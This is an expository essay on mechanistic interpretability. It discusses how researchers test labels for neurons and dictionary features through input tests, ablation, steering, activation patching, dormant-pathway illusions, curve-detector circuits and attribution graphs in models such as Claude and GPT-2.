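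Someone who thinks that content depends on use could therefore say that the neurons represent boundaries and misrepresent the watermark as one. There is a similar disagreement about whether a frog's brain represents food or small moving objects. Counterexamples show that "boundary" is the wrong description of what triggers the neurons, but to show that it is also the wrong description of what they represent, a researcher needs a reason to deny that the response to the watermark is an error.

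### Monkey neurons and an easy null

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested verbal descriptions of 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey's cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. They used "digital twins", artificial networks that predict how each recorded neuron will respond to an image. For each neuron, they selected the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, with the highest predicted responses. A language model read captions of those photographs and described what they had in common, such as a prominent eye-like shape.

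An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the researchers rotated, shifted and resized each picture to find the version with the highest predicted response. As a control, they did the same with random photographs. They counted a success if a neuron's best picture produced a predicted response above a given percentile of that neuron's responses to natural photographs.

| Area and threshold | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
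|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |

Both kinds of picture went through the same search for the best position, so the search can't explain the difference. The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons. If we treat the V4 rates at the 95th percentile as likelihoods, a success favours the description over the null by about 11 to 1.

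A comparison with an unrelated photograph does little to rule out readings close to "eye-like shape", such as "dark glossy ball" or "bright dot on a dark disc". A picture of an eye usually contains a bright dot on a dark disc, so it would also activate the neuron if one of these readings were correct. If the chance of success under the rival reading were 90%, a success would favour "eye-like shape" by only 1.07 to 1. To rule out such rivals, the researchers would also have to generate pictures from them, perhaps of black marbles and of dots on flat discs, and compare the responses.

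The language model was instructed to use concrete visual terms, for example to describe a dark, glossy sphere with a bright highlight instead of "an eye". If it says that a neuron responds to such a sphere, not eyes, that choice may come from the instructions rather than from the neuron.

The percentages also apply only to neurons the twins predict well, which were 52% of the recorded V4 neurons and 84% of those in V1. Nobody has yet shown the generated pictures to a monkey. Lad and colleagues add that nearly every stage depends on models or photographs linked to ImageNet. The random photographs pass through the same twins, so shared biases alone can't explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't test whether the descriptions would hold for drawings or scientific images.

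### Properties that never come apart

A researcher can tell two readings apart only with an input for which they predict different responses, and a dataset may not contain one. Suppose every passage in a corpus that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge also mentions San Francisco, and vice versa. "The Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" then predict the same response to every passage, so their relative probabilities stay the same however many passages the researcher reads.

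Instead, she has to construct inputs. One passage might describe the city's cable cars without mentioning the bridge, and another might move the bridge to Nevada. Ideally she would write both versions of many passages, changing as little as possible between them. The drawn patterns for the high-low frequency neurons apply the same idea by keeping the change in detail and removing the objects.

Every edit changes more than one property, though. The Nevada passage removes San Francisco, but it also introduces a desert, a millionaire and a very unlikely event. If the feature does not activate, any of these might be the reason. Several edits with different side effects are therefore better than one. A passage about a scale model of the bridge in an Ohio museum has no desert or millionaire, so if the feature does not activate there either, those two explanations become less plausible.

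A harder problem arises if the two properties always occurred together in training. Training would then have rewarded the feature equally for tracking either one, and the network's response to the Nevada passage may be an accident of how it handles strange text. In that case, the test would show what the feature does on strange text but not what it represented on ordinary text. On theories that tie content to function, the equal reward may mean that there is no fact about which property the feature represented.

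Some properties can't be separated. A closed figure with three straight sides always has three angles, so no picture can show whether a neuron responds to the sides or to the angles. Stanford discusses a similar case from physics, where Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed, and suggests dropping any claim about which is true. A researcher can likewise label the neuron "triangles" without claiming which of the two properties it responds to.

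Dropping the finer claim may be premature if other kinds of evidence remain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that new instruments and methods may let scientists distinguish theories that no evidence can separate today. Researchers studying a neural network can change a feature's activation directly, as well as choose inputs. This can separate two readings that predict the same activation on every input but different effects on the output when the activation is changed.

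## Intervening on the feature

A feature can track a property perfectly even if the network doesn't use the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that copies its input x into the first and third of its three hidden units, while the second stays at zero. The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first unit always equals the input, so the label "equals x" would pass every test on new inputs. But the unit's outgoing weight is zero, so you could set it to any value without changing the output.

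In large models too, the most active features are not always the ones that most affect the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They then removed the active features one at a time and measured how the score for "Sacramento" changed relative to "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed this difference most. A feature for California was in the top five by effect but ranked 97th by activation.

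### Three ways to change an activation

To find out whether the network uses a feature, a researcher changes its activation and lets the later layers run as usual. The three common interventions can all be written as

x′ = x + (c − a) d

Here x is the list of activations at a token, d is the feature's direction, a is the feature's activation on this input, and c is the activation the researcher wants instead. The value of a is f_i(x) for an SAE feature and d · x for a plain direction.

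Ablation sets c to zero. Feature 2,071 has an activation of 8.8 at "bridge" in "we walked across the bridge before breakfast", so ablating it there subtracts 8.8 d. This tests whether the network's output on that passage depends on the feature. If the feature supplies information about bridges, continuations that make sense only on a bridge should become less likely.

In steering, the researcher chooses c, usually far above the feature's normal range. For example, the highest recorded activation for feature 2,071 is 9.4, so ten times that would be 94. Steering tests whether the feature can produce output that fits the label, but not whether it does so at normal strength.

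In swapping, which researchers usually call activation patching, c comes from a second input. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the idea with a whole component of a model. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the component's activation, and inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. For a single direction, swapping from input A into input B gives

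x_B′ = x_B + (d · x_A − d · x_B) d

Swapping tests the more specific claim that the feature carries the difference between two inputs. If the only difference is that one has a bridge where the other has a field, the swap should make the model treat the field as a bridge. Swapping also keeps c within the range of values that the network itself produces.

### Steering the Golden Gate Bridge feature

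When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label from text that activates the feature, and they intervened on prompts where it was inactive, so the labelling did not guarantee this result. This is good evidence that the feature's effect on the output is related to the bridge.

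But this result rules out few other interpretations of the feature. A feature that only made the bridge's name more likely could have had the same effect, because a model that has just written that it is the Golden Gate Bridge will tend to keep writing as if it were.

A better test uses another feature in the same model, which fires on functions in computer code that add numbers, including functions that do so by calling another function. The researchers held this feature at five times its maximum while Sonnet read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. We would expect this wrong answer if the label "addition" is correct, but a feature that only made the model more likely to mention addition would not obviously produce it.

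### Labels based on effects

If a feature has effects of its own, a researcher can label it by those effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with the usual kind, which are based on the inputs that activate the feature. In one example, a feature's strongest inputs concern bidding and competitive offers, but the feature promotes the word "war" in several languages. The inputs and the promoted word are related, since people write of bidding wars.

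They used two methods to find out what a feature promotes. Vocabulary projection needs only one matrix multiplication:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

W_U is the model's final matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and LayerNorm is the rescaling just before it. Applying both to the feature gives w, which estimates how much the feature raises or lowers each token's score. A language model then writes a label from the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values in w. This method does not account for what the layers between the feature and the output do to it, and it worked worse in early layers. The second method, token change, runs the model on 32 random text snippets with and without the feature held at a high value, and bases the label on the tokens whose scores changed most.

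The researchers then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers steered the feature while the model under study continued open-ended prompts such as "I think that". They did the same with two random features, adjusting the strength so that each feature changed the model's predictions by a similar amount. The label passed if a judge model that read it picked the labeled feature's texts from the three sets, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

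The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The residual stream is the running total that passes through the model, to which each layer adds its result.

| Features | Label from strongest inputs | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, SAE on residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
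| Gemma-2, SAE on a layer's neurons | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1, SAE on residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, single neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

In every row, labels based on a feature's strongest inputs scored higher on the input test than both kinds of label based on its effects. In the second row, they did no better than guessing on the output test, given the 2.1-point margin of error, so someone using them to steer the model would have had almost no idea what to expect.

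Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that labels based on effects do best on the output test for all models and feature types, but the third row is an exception. In that row, the usual labels beat vocabulary projection by more than seven points and tie with token change.

The output test is also fairly easy to pass. If the steered texts are about tennis and the other two sets are about contract law and punctuation, the labels "sport" and "rackets" will both pass. The test can show that a label is better than no label, but not which of several similar labels is best.

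### When the two labels disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features, considering only labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation | Share | Label from strongest inputs | Label from vocabulary projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror | Dramatic, horror and suspense narratives |
| Different aspects that fit together | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
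| Second label more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| No clear relation | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection and purpose |

So even among labels that had passed, fewer than half of the pairs matched. The share is probably lower among features in general.

Which label gives the feature's content depends on one's view of content. If a state is about whatever it carries information about, the first example feature is about bidding. If content depends on how later parts of the system use a state, the feature may be about war. The safest course is to report separately when the feature fires and what it promotes, and to make no claim about content until a single reading accounts for both. For the bidding feature, "conflicts that people call wars" would account for both. A researcher could test this reading by checking whether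 the feature also fires on price wars and wars of words.

For the 13% of features whose labels have no clear relation, nobody has such a reading yet. One label may be wrong, because the list of strongest inputs is unrepresentative or because later layers change what the feature promotes. The feature may also connect two things that have no common name. Until then, the label to use depends on the purpose. An auditor watching for a topic needs to know what makes the feature fire, and someone steering the model needs to know what it promotes.

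Joining the two labels isn't a complete answer, although labels written from all the evidence scored well on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may do better on the input test because they are more likely to include a word that triggers the feature.

Output labels can also help with features that have no list of strongest inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired in the reference dataset and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts made 576 of the features fire. In 73% of those cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and a single token, so the result doesn't show that the features do anything in ordinary text.

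Intervening on a feature can show that its label is wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a feature of Llama 3.1 that was labelled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". They strongly suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model had written about a coffin without steering, but now it avoided that word and used others, such as "casket". Suppressing a feature for coffee should not affect a sentence about a funeral, so this is strong evidence that the feature represents the letters "coff".

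### How reliable is steering?

Ronge and colleagues were trying to reproduce Anthropic's results on a public model, and in simple cases they succeeded. Raising a coffee feature changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Other features behaved less well:

| Feature's label | Prompt | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | baseball | soccer at strength 1, tennis at strength 2 |
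| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | a margarita | coffee at strength 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

Steering with the coffee-and-health feature at strength 8 also began to damage the model's grammar. Three features in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee", but they fired on different words and had different effects when steered.

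These examples were selected, as the researchers acknowledge, so they don't show how often steering fails. Some of the oddities may also be noise, because the model chose its words partly at random and the study used a single random seed. A slight push can change which word comes out, so "soccer" may be weak evidence about the tennis feature. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each steering strength would have been more informative. If that probability rose steadily as the strength increased from 0 to 2, the oddities would not undermine the label.

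Strong steering creates a different problem, because it can produce activations that the later layers never received in training. If a feature never exceeds 9.4, training didn't determine how those layers should respond to 94. Negative steering always has this problem for SAE features of the kind described earlier, because their activations can't fall below zero. Templeton and colleagues held a feature for errors in code at minus five times its maximum, and Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug. The result is striking, but the feature never takes such a value without intervention.

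Ronge and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 29 features in which steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's score on a general knowledge test. They point out that steering a feature that has no effect would also leave the score intact. A better check is to steer at several strengths, including those the feature reaches in real text, and see whether the effect already appears at the strengths found in real text.

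### Causal relevance and causal role

Suppose ablating feature 2,071 lowers the probability of "span" as the next word. The network then depends on the feature in some way, but the same drop would occur if the feature represented large structures, if it promoted the word "span" in any context, or if removing it disturbed a later layer that needs activations of a certain size.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that someone can read out of a network from information that the network uses. They also distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation that the component performs. They treat the step from relevance to role as a separate gap in the argument, because an intervention can establish relevance while several accounts of the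 role remain possible.

One example from neuroscience is a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Suddenly silencing this region disrupts the bird's singing immediately, but if researchers destroy it permanently, the singing worsens for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution to singing.

Networks can recover too, and much faster. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers ablated some attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied across inputs. If feature 2,071 normally adds 2 points to the score for "span", and a later component responds to its absence by adding 1.5, the ablation will make the feature appear to add only half a point.

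Later components can compensate for the ablation of a feature, so a weak effect is poor evidence that the network doesn't use the feature. A researcher can check for compensation by holding those components at their pre-ablation values and measuring the effect again.

### Dormant pathways

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, an input of 1 gives hidden activations of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). The direction d = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) points equally along the first two units. The two inputs' activations along d differ by 4/√2, so swapping the second input's activation into the first adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

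The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, even though the third unit, which normally carries the input, never changed. The swap took the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no connection to the output, and used it to switch on the second, which had always been zero. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit a dormant pathway. Switching it on makes the direction appear to carry the input. If you swap the first two units completely, the activations become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

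Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". It favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and it uses the order in which the names first appear. The researchers searched two places in the model for a direction along which swapping values between sentences with opposite name orders would reverse this preference. The scores below show the average share of the preference that each swap removed. A score above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

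| What was swapped | One layer's neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that can't affect anything later in the network. The layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its activation space has no influence on the output. If a direction really carries the information, removing its disconnected part should make no difference. In the layer's neurons, removing that part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model instead of misleading it. In the residual stream, the effect remained.

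In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field.

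The first objection has some force in the toy case. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if you rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes the place of the third unit, so the distinction between real and dormant pathways is artificial. They reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a layer's neurons and the residual stream. That seems a good reason to keep the distinction for real models, at least when the claim is about where the network stores a piece of information.

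The danger is greatest when researchers choose a direction for its effect on the output, because the search can select a direction that produces the effect by any route. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations instead, so their features should be less prone to the problem. But an SAE direction in a layer's neurons can still have a large disconnected part. An easy check is to remove that part and repeat the swap.

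### A test that could tell the readings apart

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then working out which later quantities should change and which should not. Templeton and colleagues did something similar with a second prompt about Kobe Bryant, which asked for his team's biggest rival. Ablating the features for Bryant and the Lakers again had large effects. Ablating the California feature, which had mattered for the question about the state capital, now had little effect, as it should if the feature carries information about the state. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison words, they found features related to trivia questions or places in general.

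For feature 2,071, a researcher could swap the activation of 8.8 from "we walked across the bridge" into passages about a field, and write down beforehand what each reading predicts:

| Output to measure | It carries the information that there is a bridge | It only promotes the word "bridge" | It disrupts the network in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "bridge" become more likely? | Yes | Yes | No |
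| After "halfway across the field, they looked down at the", does "water" gain on "grass"? | Yes | No | In no consistent direction |
| After "they crossed the field on Tuesday, and the next day was", does "Wednesday" become less likely? | No | No | Yes |

Steering demonstrations usually report the kind of result in the first row, which can't distinguish between the first two readings, whereas the result in the second row can. The third row tests whether the swap affects unrelated processing.

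The researcher then repeats the test with random features from the same layer, pushed equally hard. This control is essential because pushing the network in almost any direction changes its output. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, swapping neurons chosen by their labels mostly worked about as well as swapping random ones. With 99 random features, there is a 1% chance that feature 2,071 would have the largest effect on "water" if it were no different from the others.

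A random feature is a weak comparison, so the test should also include a related feature, such as one for ferries. If the ferry feature raises "water" just as much, the network may be using feature 2,071 as information about being above water rather than about bridges. The researcher then needs a passage about a bridge over a railway to tell the two apart.

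## Tracing how the feature is computed

Interventions show what happens when someone changes a feature's activation, but not how the network computed that activation. To find that out, researchers trace the connections from the feature back to the input. They also trace connections forward to whatever uses the feature. The best-documented example is the curve detectors, ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1.

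### Seven arguments for "curve detector"

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Goh and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The first four are based on how the neurons respond to images, and the last three on how they connect to other neurons.

| Argument | Tests | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualisation | Inputs | Images synthesised to excite the neurons show curves, even when the method rewards variety |
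| 2. Dataset examples | Inputs | Photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately contain flawed or tilted ones |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Inputs | A simple drawn curve can raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average |
| 4. Joint tuning | Inputs | As a photograph rotates, one neuron stops firing and the next one starts |
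| 5. Feature implementation | Circuit | The weights leading into each neuron amount to a procedure for detecting curves |
| 6. Feature use | Circuit | Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| 7. Handwritten circuit | Circuit | Neurons with weights set by hand respond to drawn curves in much the same way |

The drawings also showed that tiny changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes caused large changes in activation, so the neurons are less reliable than the word "detector" suggests.

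### What makes neuron 3b:379 fire

The most data comes from one of the ten neurons, 3b:379. It fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises. The images that activate it most strongly are therefore a tiny and unusual part of what it responds to.

To study the rest, one of the researchers drew a fixed number of images at random from each band of activation, more than 800 in all, and sorted them by hand without seeing their activations. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and images with no curve. The groups matched the activations well, with clear curves at the top and wrong-way curves at the bottom. But he had put many of the images that weakly activated the neuron in the "no curve" group.

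The researchers then estimated how much each group contributes to the neuron's expected activation, which is the sum of each activation level multiplied by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the total. The invented feature 2,071, weighted in the same way, had a precision of about 50% for bridges, so this measure alone supports the label "curve" hardly better than the label "bridges". Unlike with the invented feature, the researchers could investigate the other 45%.

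They did this by attribution, which means calculating how much each earlier neuron contributed to the activation on a particular image. Before ReLU, the value of 3b:379 is a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer plus a constant, so each contribution is simply

contribution = activation of the earlier neuron × weight

The researchers made a picture of these contributions for each image. Some of the images that made the neuron fire most strongly contained clocks, and their pictures showed that the curves were responsible for the firing. For many of the "no curve" images that made the neuron fire weakly, the pictures showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. After looking at hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge. The researchers suggest that the neuron detects curves better than a person does in such cases.

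The result for clocks is convincing because anyone can see that a clock has a round edge. The result for faint curves is weaker because the attribution pictures show what excited the earlier neurons, and some of those neurons are curve detectors too. If one of them misfired on a patch of fur, the picture would contain a curve that isn't in the photograph. A second labeller could check for this by looking for the faint curves in enlarged photographs, without seeing the attribution pictures.

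The researchers chose not to report recall, because labelling errors would make it misleading. Suppose that one image patch in 10,000 contains a clear curve at the right angle and that neuron 3b:379 fires strongly on every one. If the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the patches where the neuron is silent, these mistakes will far outnumber the real curves, and the neuron's measured recall will be about 1% even though it never missed a curve.

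### The procedure in the weights

The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Those neurons are built from still simpler line detectors, which are built from filters that respond to edges and stripes.

A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each curve detector, with one weight for each position in the image patch. If the earlier neuron detects curves of the same orientation as the curve detector, the large positive weights form a curve. The curve detector therefore adds up evidence that the image contains a bit of curve running in the right direction at each point along an arc. If the earlier neuron detects curves of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

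In a simplified version with invented numbers, the neuron checks three points on an arc. It adds 1 for each point where something runs along the arc, subtracts 1 for each point where a curve bends the opposite way, then subtracts 0.5 and applies ReLU.

| Image | Points that fit | Points that oppose | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at the right angle | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Corner with both sides touching the arc | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
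| Straight line touching the arc | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clock numerals without the rim | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Curve bending the opposite way | 0 | 3 | −3.5 | 0 |

The real neurons behave similarly. They respond weakly to some straight edges, and they respond to a corner most strongly when both of its sides line up with the arc. Rounding off a drawn corner raised the activation. The weights show that one procedure produces all these responses, although someone looking only at a list of images could mistake the weak ones for a second function.

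The negative weights may also explain why the ten neurons don't respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, although the simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer respond to them faintly. Subtracting the evidence for opposite curves would remove that faint response.

Each of the neurons has the same pattern of weights, rotated to its preferred angle. This further supports the interpretation, because a procedure worked out from one neuron correctly predicts the connections of the others.

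Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested the procedure by building a small network that follows it. One of them set its roughly 50,000 weights by hand, without copying those of the trained network. The hand-set neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. But they handled variations in colour and texture less well, so the procedure explains how the network detects a plain curve but doesn't fully explain how it detects one in a photograph.

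### How the arguments add up

The combined strength of the seven arguments depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a false label has a 20% chance of passing each of four tests, and a true label always passes. If the tests are independent, a false label has a 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, chance of passing all four, so four passes favour the true label by 625 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a blind spot that lets the false label pass them all. The false label's chance of passing becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2%, and the odds fall to 19 to 1. One more test without the blind spot would raise the odds to 97 to 1, while any number of further tests with it could raise them to at most 20 to 1.

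All four input tests could miss a stimulus that is rare and excites the neuron only moderately. The drawings and rotations vary curves, lines and corners, so they can't reveal a response to something else. Feature visualisation searches for whatever excites the neuron most, so it can miss weaker stimuli. The photographs could reveal a second kind of stimulus, but only if it is common enough to appear in the sample.

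The implementation argument adds the most because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of images. Anything that excites a curve detector must act through the weights leading into it. The researchers found no sign of a second cause in those weights, although they don't understand the role of many smaller ones. The argument also relies on the labels of earlier neurons, which the researchers could check here by following the connections back through a few layers to the pixels, which need no interpretation.

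The evidence from how later neurons use the feature is less independent. It relies on labelling those neurons, for example as "circle detectors", and someone who already believes that their inputs are curve detectors may apply such a label too readily.

The handwritten circuit shows that the procedure works, which someone might have misjudged from reading the weights alone. But it uses the same account of the procedure as the implementation argument and the same kind of drawings as the synthetic examples. It also can't reveal a second function in the original feature, because nobody built one into the copy. Running both networks on ordinary photographs would be more informative, since any photograph that activates the original but not the copy may point to something missing from the account.

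Olah and colleagues claim that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, and that any other stimulus that activates them must be rare or have a weaker effect. The evidence justifies a claim of that scope, and few labels in the field are as well supported.

Circuit arguments are more useful for complicated features such as dog heads, because it is hard to draw a systematic set of test images for them. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads facing in any direction. A neuron that responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement would be activated most strongly by much the same photographs. But over several layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, with each pathway inhibiting the other, and then combines them. Some of the neurons respond to a head joined to a neck only if the head is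 on the correct side. These connections are evidence that the arrangement of the parts matters, though not decisive evidence, because the parts of a head also influence the later neurons through more direct routes.

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and they were right, but a first glance at BERT's neuron 221 would have been just as persuasive and wrong. Studying ten neurons took months, so nobody will study every feature in a dictionary of 34 million this way.

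### Attribution graphs

Tracing a feature is harder in a language model because there are more layers between the feature and the input, the neurons are often polysemantic, and attention heads move information between tokens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented a method from Anthropic that makes the task manageable by studying one prompt at a time. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to a particular output and how much each contributed to the others.

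1. The researchers train a dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder's features reproduce what a layer's neurons compute from their input, instead of rebuilding its activations as an SAE's do. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

2. They run the prompt and add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, meaning the amounts of information that each token receives from the others. The substitute model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

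3. They calculate the contribution of each feature to each later feature as activation × weight, just as for the clocks. A feature's total before its threshold is the sum of the contributions it receives.

4. They remove the parts that matter least. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Then they group related features by hand.

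5. They test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method, with a dictionary of 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One of the prompts was "calc: 36+59=".

The graph shows two main routes to the answer. One estimates the sum, using features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and for a total near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for sums ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

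The feature in the middle of the second route, for 6 + 9, works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries as an intermediate step. Before its threshold is applied, a feature's value is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If a feature for "the sum is 5" took its input directly from the numbers and fired for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the contributions for these two pairs add up to the same total as those for the first two.

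When the researchers reversed the sign of the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. Reversing the feature for 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such number patterns. The interventions do support dividing the computation into two routes, one for the size of the sum and one for its last digit, because suppressing the features in either route left the other mostly intact.

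### The feature for 6 + 9

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that this feature also fires in texts where nobody has written a sum. Here are three of them, with the calculation that seems to explain each firing:

| Text | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Astronomical table in which a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes | 6 + 39 = 45 |
| Business table in which costs rise by about $9,000 a row, from $26,880 to $35,820 | 26 + 9 = 35 (thousands) |
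| Citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count up from 1959 | 1959 + 36 = 1995 |

A reader who didn't know the calculations behind the examples would see columns of figures and a bibliography. "Numbers in tables and references" would be a reasonable label, and it might do quite well on a detection test against random text. Another reader might call the feature polysemantic. The examples make sense together only once you know that in each one the model is about to write a number, and that working it out involves adding 6 and 9.

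The list alone can't establish this reading, because a reader can easily find a 6 and a 9 after the fact in a page full of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues say the feature often fires for such a reason, but they don't report how often. Their intervention on the *Polymer* citation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a reader finding the digits. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

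When the model is run on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the feature responds to pairs ending in 6 and 9, rather than to every pair whose sum ends in 5, such as 2 + 3. This is evidence against the reading that the feature only means "the next number ends in 5". The swap doesn't rule out that reading, since replacing a feature for 5 with a feature for 8 would also turn 1995 into 1998.

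That tests inputs rather than the circuit, and it completely describes when the feature fires on sums of this form. But the researchers tried it because they were tracing how the model does addition. Someone who had seen only tables and citations would have had little reason to think of it. Tracing therefore helps with the problem of readings nobody has considered, because it can suggest ones that the examples would not.

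Tracing can also correct a label inferred from a feature's effects. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model outputs 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting 9, as they would if 9 were the final answer, but other features detect the upcoming multiplication and use the 9 as an intermediate result. The label "makes the model say 9" would leave out this second use.

Asking the model how it works cannot replace tracing the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, but the graph for its answer showed the two routes instead. It is still unknown how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

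### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is hard to quantify. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is a share of prompts, so it doesn't measure how often tracing would settle a feature's label.

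The substitute model may work differently from the original. Without error nodes or fixed attention, the substitute built from the largest dictionary for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so 50% may understate the match on ordinary text. Adding error nodes and fixing attention makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so that match doesn't show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

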